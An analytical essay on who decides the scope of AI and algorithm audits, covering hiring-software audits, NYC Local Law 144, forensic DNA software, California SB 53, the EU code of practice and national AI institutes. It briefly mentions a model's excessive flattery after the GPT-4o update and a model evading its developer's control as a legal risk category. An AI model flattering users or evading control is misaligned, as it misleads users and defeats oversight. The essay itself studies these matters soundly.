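A panel that met once a year to set priorities wouldn't hold up any release, since companies already write their safety frameworks in advance. This would address another objection companies might raise, that panels take months while outside testers sometimes get only days with a model. The panel could miss a danger that emerged between meetings, so staff would need the power to add tests. Letting them drop tests without asking the panel would be riskier, because they could remove inconvenient ones.

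The hardest question is who counts as affected. A panel of 100 people drawn at random has a 37% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Organizers can reserve seats for small groups, as *DisaBench* in effect did by inviting only people with a connection to disability, but then they have to decide which groups get seats. For an engineered virus, everyone in the world counts as affected, and most of them have never used the company's products. If the company picks the panel's members, it can still steer the result by inviting people who share its priorities.

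## Disputes over scope in audits of hiring and other algorithms

Algorithm auditors have argued about scope for longer than auditors of frontier AI developers, and have completed more audits. Most of the systems they examine do one job, such as ranking job applicants, so choosing what to test should be easier than for a chatbot. Auditors, companies and lawmakers still disagree about which people, harms and uses an audit should cover.

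### Scoping as the first stage of an audit

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a five-stage method for companies to audit their own AI systems before release. The stages are scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. During scoping, the auditors read the product team's plans, confirm which ethical principles the company has committed to, list the intended uses, and look for similar systems that others have deployed, but they do little with the system itself. They then write an ethical review, which identifies whom the system is likely to affect and how, and a social impact assessment, which estimates how severe the harms could be in its intended setting.

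The paper illustrates the method with two invented products. One is software that screens families for child abuse, where a missed case could end in a child's death and a false alarm could separate a family. The other is a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. Auditors who ask whom this seemingly harmless booth might fail would think of people with autism and people from cultures with different norms about smiling.

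Raji and colleagues treat some of these choices as value judgments. They write that whether to prioritize avoiding false positives or false negatives "is a question about values". They also want independent experts and people from marginalized groups to take part in the ethical review, because developers may not notice their own assumptions. But in their method, auditors judge a product by the company's own principles, and the audit begins after someone has decided which products to audit.

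### Face-analysis companies inside and outside an audit

Outside auditors can choose both which products to test and what standard to apply. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that classifies faces as male or female. The three products had error rates of 21% to 35% for darker-skinned women and at most 1% for lighter-skinned men. Raji told The Markup in *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) that the companies were named to start a public conversation.

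*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test after all three companies had released new versions of their software. The error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. The paper also tested two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's software was wrong 31% of the time for darker-skinned women, and software from Kairos, a smaller company, was wrong 22.5% of the time. These rates were about as bad as the other three companies' rates before the first audit.

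This suggests, but doesn't prove, that companies fix what an audit covers. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos the first time, so they may have been improving too. The audit also covered only guessing gender, and a system that gets better at that doesn't necessarily get better at matching a suspect's face to a photo.

Outside auditors choose what to audit partly based on what they can access. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 audits of public-facing algorithms. Of these, 25 examined search engines and 12 examined advertising, while Twitter, TikTok and LinkedIn got little attention. Hiring software is especially hard to test from outside, because a researcher can't easily submit a thousand job applications and see how the software scores them.

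### Which tools and people New York's law covers

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain software tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent audit every year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

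The law covers software based on machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules say this happens when an employer does one of three things:

1. relies only on the tool's output,
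2. gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or
3. uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on human judgment or other factors.

Suppose an employer ranks applicants by a total in which the software's score counts for 40%, an interview for 30% and a work sample for 30%. The law covers the software at these weights, but probably not if the employer changes them to 33%, 34% and 33%, although the software still influences every ranking. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet the definition, and applicants can't see the weights.

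The audit must compare applicants by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these. It doesn't have to cover age, disability or pregnancy. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) cites research on the public comments about the rules, which found that industry lobbying influenced both the definition of a covered tool and the choice of groups. Difficulty of measurement can't fully explain the omission of age, since the hiring software company HireVue was already checking its products for age bias in 2020.

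### What the impact ratio leaves out

The main number in these audits is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances 30 of the men and 20 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67. For software that only gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

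US regulators use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 doesn't require any particular ratio, so the employer in this example could post the result and keep using the software, though it might be sued under other laws. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, point out that 0.8 comes from legal tradition and that no evidence shows it represents unfairness better than 0.7 or 0.9 would. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, criticize computer scientists for treating this one part of discrimination law as if it were the whole.

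A good ratio can also hide a bad outcome. The cases in this table are invented, and each starts with 100 men and 100 women.

| What happens | Impact ratio for women | What the ratio doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| The software advances 30 men and 20 women | 0.67 | Whether the people it chose were the best qualified |
| It advances 25 men and 25 women, none of them over 50 | 1.00 | That it rejected every older applicant |
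| It advances 30 men and 30 women at random | 1.00 | That it is useless |
| It scores 50 men and 50 women above the median, and the employer interviews the top 16 men and 4 women | 1.00 | That the ratio among those interviewed is 0.25 |

The last case matters because employers set different cutoffs for the same software. The law also lets an employer pool its data with data from other employers that use the software. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data in a posted audit came from the employer that posted it.

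Another problem is that many applicants don't state their race or sex. Suppose the software advances 300 of 1,000 men and 270 of 1,000 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.9, and rejects another 500 people whose sex is unknown. If all 500 were women, the true rate for women would be 270 / 1,500, or 18%, and the ratio would be 0.6. Of the 116 audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 83% lacked data on the race or sex of some applicants. If the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, 28% of the ratios they checked would be below 0.8. In the worst case for each group, 70% could have been.

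The law lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids ratios based on a handful of people, but it often excludes Native Americans and Pacific Islanders, so a tool could reject every Pacific Islander for years without this appearing in an audit.

### Who complies, and who checks

In the fall of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell students look for audits on the websites of 391 employers, with up to 30 minutes for each. The students found 18 audit reports (4.6%) and 13 notices to applicants (3.3%). Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

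The other employers may not have broken the law. An employer without a posted audit might use no hiring software, might have decided that its software isn't covered, or might have hidden the audit so well that the students missed it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether an employer is violating the law. The researchers contacted the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. One employer posted an audit along with a disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

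In the posted audits, only 9 of 386 impact ratios (2.3%) were below 0.8. (The paper gives the share above 0.8 as 96%, but 377 of 386 is 97.7%.) Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, though hiring software may be as fair as the posted ratios suggest. Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad ratio, since it could help someone sue them, while the city fines them at most $1,500 per violation per day.

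Gerchick and colleagues found worse results in their larger collection, which runs to November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. Very similar software could produce both this result and the finding that almost all ratios pass, because each audit can report many ratios. An audit that reports two sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups and their 14 combinations has 23 ratios. If each had an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about 42% of such audits would include at least one failing ratio.

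In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforces the law. DLA Piper reports that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The staff also tested the city's hotline, and 75% of their calls about hiring software never reached the department. None of the 17 is a proven violation, but a few borderline cases can't explain so large a difference.

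Better checks of posted audits won't catch an employer that wrongly decides its tool isn't covered and posts nothing. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate, which could help identify such employers. City of New York's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees, a much broader question than how selection rates differ by sex and race.

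### Two voluntary audits

HireVue and pymetrics, which both sell software for screening job candidates, let outsiders audit their products in 2020, before any law required it. The two audits had very different scopes.

HireVue hired ORCAA, a consultancy led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, to audit its hiring software. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of the software, a ready-made assessment for people early in their careers. Candidates answer questions on video and play games, and the software scores them on qualities such as adaptability. The highest-ranked candidates get an interview, the lowest-ranked are rejected, and a person reviews the rest. The audit left out the assessments HireVue designs for individual clients.

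ORCAA asked people with a stake in HireVue's software how it could fail them, including groups that represent minority and neuro-atypical candidates. Their concerns led to the discovery that HireVue had been setting aside about 5% of videos for human scoring because they contained too little speech, and that this happened at different rates for different ethnic groups. A major reason was that minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know." HireVue now lets the software score these answers. This closed the gap in how often videos are set aside, but it doesn't by itself show that the new scores are fair.

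ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues," but wrote that the audit wasn't comprehensive and that the chosen use was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. ORCAA had encouraged the company to pick a challenging case. However, HireVue (2021) quoted the favorable conclusion in its press release and called the assessment "a representative use case."

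Several publications accused HireVue of misrepresenting the audit. Liz O'Sullivan, who co-founded a company that monitors AI systems for bias, told The Markup that turning the analysis into marketing undermined the legitimacy of the whole field. HireVue answered that it had published the report, that the press release named the specific use, and that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use. HireVue's chief data scientist added that the chosen use overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates take. O'Neil said she could not comment, so the auditors' only public reply is the caveats already in their report.

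HireVue's defense is fair about the narrow scope, since its auditor requested that limit and both of them disclosed it. But the press release replaced the auditor's caution about representativeness with the opposite claim, and someone who read only the press release couldn't have known. The audit also had limits unrelated to the chosen use. ORCAA didn't examine the software's code or training data, and it accepted HireVue's word on whether the company had made the promised fixes.

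Pymetrics said it removed bias from its models before clients used them. For each model, it divided the lowest group's pass rate by the highest group's and retrained the model if the ratio violated the four-fifths rule. According to *Algorithm Audits*, a team at Northeastern University audited the company and mainly checked whether its source code carried out this process as described.

Critics object that such audits examine a narrow range of concerns that the developer has set in advance. If the answer to the team's main question is yes, pymetrics does what it says, but 0.8 may still be a poor threshold and the software may still fail to pick people who do the job well. The company's chief executive told HR Brew, in *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022), that a separate validation study was under review for publication. The team's independence is also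 open to question, since *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, has eight authors, four of whom worked for pymetrics. The paper recommends audits that are practical and constructive as well as independent, so that companies have more reason to take part. This matters for voluntary audits, because a company that expects an unlimited investigation can refuse.

Neither scope was clearly better. Northeastern's main question would not have revealed the problem with short answers, while ORCAA could have missed a programming error that made the bias checks meaningless.

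### Audit washing

An audit can do harm by lending credibility to an inadequate system. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) describes this false assurance as audit washing. The definition depends on the audit's effect, so an honest auditor can contribute to audit washing without intending to.

Some of the clearest examples come from New York, where Gerchick and colleagues found audits that used randomly generated scores instead of real applicants' scores. With enough random scores, every group's ratio will be close to 1, whatever the software does. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the law requires auditors to check only sex, race and ethnicity. One auditor reported whether tools "passed" its standards even when most applicants' demographic data were missing. The researchers found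 no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

HireVue is a less clear case, since nobody has shown that its software was inadequate. The press release exaggerated what the audit covered, but whether the audit gave *false* assurance depends on how the untested assessments perform.

### DNA software and a standard that asks too little

Jin and colleagues studied audits of forensic DNA software, where the stakes are higher than in hiring. When a crime scene sample contains DNA from several people, US forensic laboratories often use software to estimate how strongly the DNA points to a suspect. The software calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the DNA fits two hypotheses, such as that the suspect contributed to the sample and that only unknown people did. The analyst has to enter an estimate of how many people contributed, and a wrong estimate can change the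 result.

Laboratories must test the software before they use it in casework. A 2020 national standard, ASB 018, describes how. The tests are meant to establish which kinds of samples the software handles reliably, so that courts know when to trust it. In at least two federal cases, judges excluded results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had tested.

The researchers examined five audit reports from four laboratories, all on a program called STRmix. When they interpreted ambiguous requirements as generously as possible, all five reports could count as compliant. But none used the errors found to restrict the kinds of samples the software should analyze.

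The audits also left out much of what can go wrong in practice:

- *The analyst.* Two laboratories gave the software the true number of contributors, which an analyst in a real case doesn't know. In one New York City audit that did use analysts' estimates, they underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and some of the software's misses followed from this.
- *Relatives.* Related people have similar DNA, which makes false matches more likely. Only two of the five audits created samples specifically to test this.
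- *A definition of failure.* Maryland's audit reported false negative rates of up to 16% and said the software performed "as expected", without having stated what it expected.

The standard's wording allows all of this. It defines the system as software, with or without hardware, which excludes the analyst. It directs laboratories to "consider" the effect of a wrong estimate and to test samples like those they intend to analyze, but it doesn't require them to measure that effect or specify which samples they intend to analyze.

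These findings are better evidence of what the standard permits than of how laboratories behave. The five reports are a small part of the roughly one hundred that probably exist. Three of the five predate the standard, and only Maryland's states that it follows the standard. A stricter reader might also have failed some of them. Still, a judge in one case counted compliance with the standard in favor of admitting the evidence, so defendants bear the risk if compliance can mean this little.

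### Broad audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act has a much broader scope than New York's law. It requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess risks in four areas: illegal content, fundamental rights, democratic processes, and other harms, including gender-based violence and harm to public health. The companies must also pay for independent audits of whether they meet their obligations.

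Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, point out that the law doesn't specify how companies should assess their algorithms. They warn that traditional auditing firms may standardize the work until little of the original ambition remains, especially with tight deadlines and layers of subcontractors. They based this forecast on the legal texts, corporate submissions and the services that firms were advertising. The incentive to standardize is clear, though, because an auditor can quickly confirm that a platform wrote a risk assessment on elections, while finding out whether its recommendations distorted an election could take years.

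The law lists many more harms than Local Law 144 does, but it lets the company and its auditor decide what counts as examining them, so the scope can be narrower in practice than it is on paper.

### The case for a narrow scope

Some auditors argue that audits are valuable because their scope is narrow. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) proposes modeling AI audits on financial ones. A financial auditor judges whether a company's accounts follow the rules, not whether the company is a good investment. An AI auditor would check a system against published criteria, each of which must allow a clear verdict based on evidence the auditor can get. Lam and colleagues write that a "precise and narrow audit scope" makes it possible to measure and compare how well audits perform.

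The writers all worked for BABL AI, a company that sells audits under Local Law 144, so they have an interest in audits that firms can complete quickly. They also prefer that the audited company run the tests and the auditor check the evidence, because auditors may be less impartial about tests they ran themselves. They concede that direct testing may better protect against rubber-stamping.

Criticism of Local Law 144 unexpectedly supports their argument. An impact ratio can't be higher than 1, because the law divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. Gerchick and colleagues found ratios above 1 in 54% of audits, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. The researchers could detect this from the published numbers because the law gives a formula. Nobody could show in the same way that a forensic laboratory had failed to "consider" something.

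But an audit can be precise without being narrow. Lawmakers could require auditors to use the same formula to calculate an impact ratio for applicants over 40. They could also require the ratio at the cutoff the employer uses instead of at the median. Either change would cost money and require data, but the auditor's verdict would be just as clear.

Bias against disabled applicants is harder to measure, because employers often don't collect data on disability and disabilities differ so much that a single ratio would not be very informative. ORCAA described HireVue's plans in this area as exploratory because of the lack of data. Auditors could still check whether an employer tells candidates in advance what a test will require, whether it offers an alternative, and how long candidates who request one have to wait. For a blind applicant who can't play a game on a touchscreen, this information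 would be more useful than the impact ratio for women.

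## How laws and government institutes set the scope

New York's hiring law specifies which groups of applicants auditors must compare. Newer laws on advanced AI similarly define a type of risk, and developers must assess whatever fits the definition. Developers may test for other harms, but these laws don't require it.

### California's definition of catastrophic risk

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess "catastrophic risk". They must also summarize their assessments when they release a new model, which they can do in a system card.

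A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

1. It gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
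2. Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

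Suppose a developer foresees that its model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, and that releasing the agent in a crowded station would seriously injure 60 people. The developer has to assess this risk because more than 50 people would be seriously injured in a single incident, and the model would have given expert-level help with a chemical weapon.

Suppose that many employers use the same model to rank job applicants, and that 100,000 people miss out on a job because it ranks them unfairly. If each loses $20,000 in wages, the total is $2 billion, twice the law's threshold for damage. The harm would still fall outside the definition, because unfair ranking isn't one of the three kinds of conduct it covers. The loss also comes from thousands of separate decisions, and lost wages probably don't count as damage to property. The rankings may violate other laws, but SB 53 doesn't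 require the developer to test for unfair ranking.

Some cases outside the definition look much more like catastrophes. The cases in this table are also invented.

| Foreseen harm | Catastrophic risk under SB 53? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| A novice makes a nerve agent with the model's help and injures 60 people | Yes | Expert-level help with a weapon |
| The same attack, but a public textbook has nearly the same instructions | No | Publicly available information |
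| A hacker closely directs the model in a cyberattack that does $2 billion in damage | Probably not | A human supervises the model |
| An unsupervised agent at a waterworks miscalculates a dose and kills 60 people | Probably not | An honest mistake isn't murder or assault |
| The model unfairly costs 100,000 applicants a job | No | Not one of the three kinds of conduct |

The hacker is the most surprising case, because developers already put a lot of work into testing whether their models help human attackers. A company that stopped this testing would probably still satisfy this part of the law if it kept testing for attacks that a model carries out alone.

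### Why California chose these harms

*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains the choice of harms. An expert group convened by the governor had recommended focusing on "marginal risk", meaning risk beyond what society is used to from earlier technologies such as search engines. The committee argued that all three kinds of conduct used to require expert knowledge. For example, a search engine can help someone read about deadly pathogens, but an advanced model can combine the information and guide the person through making one.

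The same analysis lists bias, privacy violations, deepfakes and job losses among the risks that have already had real-world effects. It describes loss of control and widespread harm by malicious actors as less established. The legislature required assessments of some of the less certain harms and left out several that were already happening. That priority can be reasonable when nobody could undo the less certain harms. But the marginal-risk principle gives less weight to a harm because people are used to it, even though a familiar harm can still be serious. OpenAI makes a similar judgment when it tracks only harms that are "net new".

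An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives the definition's threshold as more than 100 people, which legislators later lowered to 50. Evidence about AI couldn't have settled whether 75 victims should be enough to trigger a legal duty. Legislators also narrowed the bill to address its opponents' concerns, removing a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and deciding that a fall in the value of shares would not count as lost property.

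Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. He warned that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", and objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was making critical decisions or using sensitive data. SB 53 also focuses on the largest models without accounting for these factors. But its duties are much lighter, which addresses his other complaint that SB 1047 applied stringent standards to even the most basic uses of a large model.

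### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its own law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amendment in March 2026.

New York's frontier AI law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment replaced New York's own definition of the harms with California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same figures as California's definition, 50 people and $1 billion, and the same three kinds of conduct.

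Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition "virtually identical" to the other two. The law also takes effect at the start of 2027, but under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the duty to publish a framework begins on January 1, 2028. From that date, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the results. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

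The Illinois auditors will check whether a developer has complied with the law's section on frameworks, including whether it follows its own framework. The law firm Akerman points out that the law doesn't give Illinois the power to say which models are good or bad. An auditor could therefore report that a company ran every test it promised, without asking whether it should have promised others. The audits are still an improvement on the California and New York laws, which have no comparable check.

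All three states require developers to list the languages a model supports, but not the languages in which they tested it for catastrophic risk. A company whose model supports 100 languages could test it for weapons risks only in English and still meet the disclosure rule by listing all 100.

The states also differ in how easily they can revise the scope. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers, not to the definition of catastrophic risk. In New York and Illinois, the responsible agencies can recommend changes to any part of the law in their annual reports, which start in 2028 and 2029.

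Other laws may cover some of the missing harms. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that most state AI laws and proposals focus on bias, discrimination or consumer deception. But a law against discrimination usually applies to the employer or landlord who uses a model, so it doesn't ensure that the developer tests the model before release.

### How the EU code treated discrimination

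The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks". They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted between the fall of 2024 and July 2025. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the drafters received 427 submissions before they started, 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second.

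The early drafts treated discrimination as a risk that every developer must assess. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* reports that the third draft, from March 2025, moved discrimination to an optional list, which also included risks to privacy, freedom of expression, the environment and democratic processes. Four risks remained compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

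The drafters wrote that the optional risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", such as those on data protection and online platforms. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a civil liberties group went through these laws one by one:

- *The rest of the AI Act.* Most of its protections for fundamental rights apply to finished AI systems, and a system built on an advanced model may not fall into any regulated category.
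- *Data protection law.* Regulators were still working out how it applies to AI models.
- *The Digital Services Act.* Its duty to assess risks to rights covers only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- *The Digital Markets Act.* It covers only designated companies and doesn't require them to assess risks to rights.

This is a good answer to the claim that other laws already cover these risks. It is a weaker argument that the code must cover them, because lawmakers could instead close the gaps by changing those laws.

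The drafters' second argument was based on the AI Act's wording. The act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Much weaker models can also discriminate, so discrimination may not be specific to such capabilities. The Center for Democracy and Technology replied that scale matters as well, since many products may rely on one advanced model. It also cited research finding that larger models can become more prejudiced against speakers of African American English, even as they get better at understanding the dialect. That finding directly addresses the drafters' argument, but it concerns one type of prejudice in one language.

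CAIDP, an AI policy organization that took part in the drafting, also objected, saying the draft moved further from the spirit of the AI Act. The 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) warned that developers could withhold information about optional risks from companies that build products on their models. The version of the letter published by the Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) added that outside assessors would examine only the risks that developers had identified. By contrast, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, complained that some provisions would use up "finite risk management resources" without clear benefit.

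### The final list

The final version of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) automatically includes the four risks from the third draft's compulsory list in a developer's assessment. The developer then lists other possible risks, analyzes them, and adds those it decides are systemic.

The appendix reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives examples for the developer's list, including risks to non-discrimination, privacy, public mental health, the environment and the welfare of animals and other non-humans. A developer following the second route would list discrimination, then ask whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through products built on the model. If all three answers are yes, the developer gives discrimination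 a full assessment, as it does bioweapons. If it concludes that older models discriminate just as much, it can answer no to the first question and stop.

The final text therefore requires developers to consider discrimination but lets them decide whether to assess it further. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin says the drafters "seesawed" on the definition, but on this point the final text is close to the third draft, from March, in which developers also had to consider foreseeable risks on the optional list.

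In a statement accompanying the final code, the chairs and vice-chairs said they had faced "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". They described a link to the most advanced capabilities as the core of the act's definition of systemic risk, and they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be covered. The drafters couldn't rewrite the act, but its definition also mentions fundamental rights, and its recitals name harmful bias and discrimination. They therefore had some room to choose, and they had chosen differently in earlier drafts.

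The code also affects which versions developers test, because it defines a "model" to include the most advanced versions, versions with few or no safeguards, and widely used versions. A developer can't satisfy it by testing only the well-protected version on its own website. The developer must also consider the software that it can reasonably foresee others building the model into. The code is broader in this respect than the three state laws, which leave the choice of versions largely to the developer's framework.

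### Proportionality

EU lawyers often use a proportionality test to decide whether a requirement goes too far. The third draft of the code stated the test in three parts: a measure should be suitable for its aim, necessary to achieve it, and not excessively burdensome compared with it. The final code says more briefly that scrutiny of a risk should be proportionate to the risk.

Suppose a regulator is considering whether to require a test of how a model answers Polish-language questions about self-harm. In this invented example, an automated test costs €20,000 and finds 80 of the model's 100 faults. A test with native speakers costs €200,000 and finds 95.

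Both tests are suitable, because both find faults. This is mostly a factual question, although someone has to decide which answers count as faults.

Whether the expensive test is necessary depends on the aim. The automated test is enough to find most of the faults, but finding at least 90% of them requires the test with native speakers. The regulator has to choose the aim before an expert can say what is necessary, and so makes a value judgment earlier than the three-part test suggests.

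The final part is whether the burden is excessive. The better test costs €180,000 more and finds 15 more faults, or €12,000 per additional fault. That would be a high price for finding an awkwardly worded answer, but a low one for finding one that might push someone toward suicide. Cost figures can rule out wasteful tests, such as one that costs more and finds less, but they can't determine how much finding a fault is worth.

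The third draft made one such judgment explicit by calling for stricter measures for "uncertain risks of severe harm", and the final code similarly invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists can't yet fully assess. A regulator who follows this rule will sometimes spend more on investigating an unlikely pandemic than on a common but milder harm with better evidence. Many people would agree with that choice, but someone who wanted to prevent as much expected harm as possible might not.

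Within the code, proportionality governs only how closely a developer examines a systemic risk. It doesn't apply to risks the developer has already ruled out, so a developer that has ruled out discrimination could skip a test for it, even if the test were cheap and effective.

### Government institutes in Britain, the US and China

Government institutes also choose what to test, usually under instructions that are easier to change than a law. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

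The government can defend the institute's focus on security as a division of labor, since Britain has other regulators for discrimination and data protection. The institute's access to unreleased models also suits weapons tests, which few others can run, but it would be just as useful for finding bias. The government's decision to use that access for security is a judgment about which harms matter most, or at least which ones other bodies can handle later.

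The US institute changed its name to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. That September it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering their abilities, their security and whether they repeated Chinese state narratives. The center reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. This result is useful to anyone who might rely on DeepSeek for news or history, but it doesn't establish that the American models are politically neutral, because a test made up of one government's narratives can't show whether a model repeats another government's.

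China's security requirements for generative AI services, first issued in February 2024, list 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system. Another covers discrimination based on traits such as ethnicity, belief, gender and age. Chinese developers therefore have to test for discrimination, which the British institute excluded from its focus and which EU developers can rule out after considering it.

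The American and Chinese tests could also grade the same answer in opposite ways. A model that frankly described the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989 would do well on the American test for state narratives, but its developer would have trouble getting it approved in China. The two governments may disagree about whether the answer is a fault even if they agree about what the model wrote.

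The three governments' choices in these examples aren't necessarily equally good. A test that penalizes false statements gives users information they can check, while one that penalizes accurate criticism of a government helps keep information from them. But preferring the first test depends on valuing accuracy and free expression, and test scores alone can't justify those values.

### Whether elected bodies should set the scope

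The main argument for letting legislatures choose is that they have a better claim than companies to make value judgments for the public. Voters can remove legislators, and the reasons for a law are often on record. The California analysis names the companies and groups on each side of SB 53, including Anthropic in favor and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, against. The state senate had approved the bill 37 to 0. Outsiders seldom get such a detailed account of how a company chose the harms in its system card.

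This argument has limits, because people everywhere use models developed in California but only Californians elect the state's legislature. Lobbying can also influence a law, as the concessions to SB 53's opponents show. Still, the public could see those concessions and argue about them before the vote.

Laws can also make the scope of testing more consistent. A company can drop a harm from its own framework, as OpenAI did with persuasion, but the legislature would have to amend SB 53 to remove one from the law. Because three states use the same definition, regulators and journalists can compare what different companies say about the same risks. Each company still chooses its own methods and thresholds, so the tests themselves are not standardized.

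The main argument for leaving the scope open is that lawmakers can't foresee every harm. Few would have thought to make a law cover excessive flattery before the GPT-4o update in April 2025, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk still wouldn't include it.

Political swings also make the scope unstable. Drafters in Brussels changed discrimination from compulsory to optional within a few months, and a government announcement changed the British institute's focus. If each new government rewrites the list, researchers may be unable to compare models over time, and evaluators may hesitate to invest in tests that the next minister could abandon. Legislation is more stable than an institute's remit, but this also makes its mistakes harder to correct.

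Leaving the scope open, however, gives the decision to companies, whose priorities also change with the political climate, as one developer interviewed by Reuel and colleagues said about bias. Politics therefore still affects the scope, and the practical choice is how much to fix in law and how much to leave to developers.

The EU code combines a short compulsory list with a duty to look for other risks. This is probably better than a fixed list or no list, because a developer that notices a new harm can't ignore it just because it wasn't on the list in 2025. The chairs also recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. The weak point is that developers decide for themselves whether an unlisted risk is systemic, and need only publish summaries where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

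Independent auditors could help if the law required them to look for omissions from developers' tests. An Illinois auditor, for example, could report that a developer had found signs of a serious harm in its usage records but left it out of its tests, and could publish the developer's reason. The auditor wouldn't need to decide whether the reason was good enough. Legislators could use the report to decide whether to add the harm to the law.

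## How a limited test becomes a general safety claim

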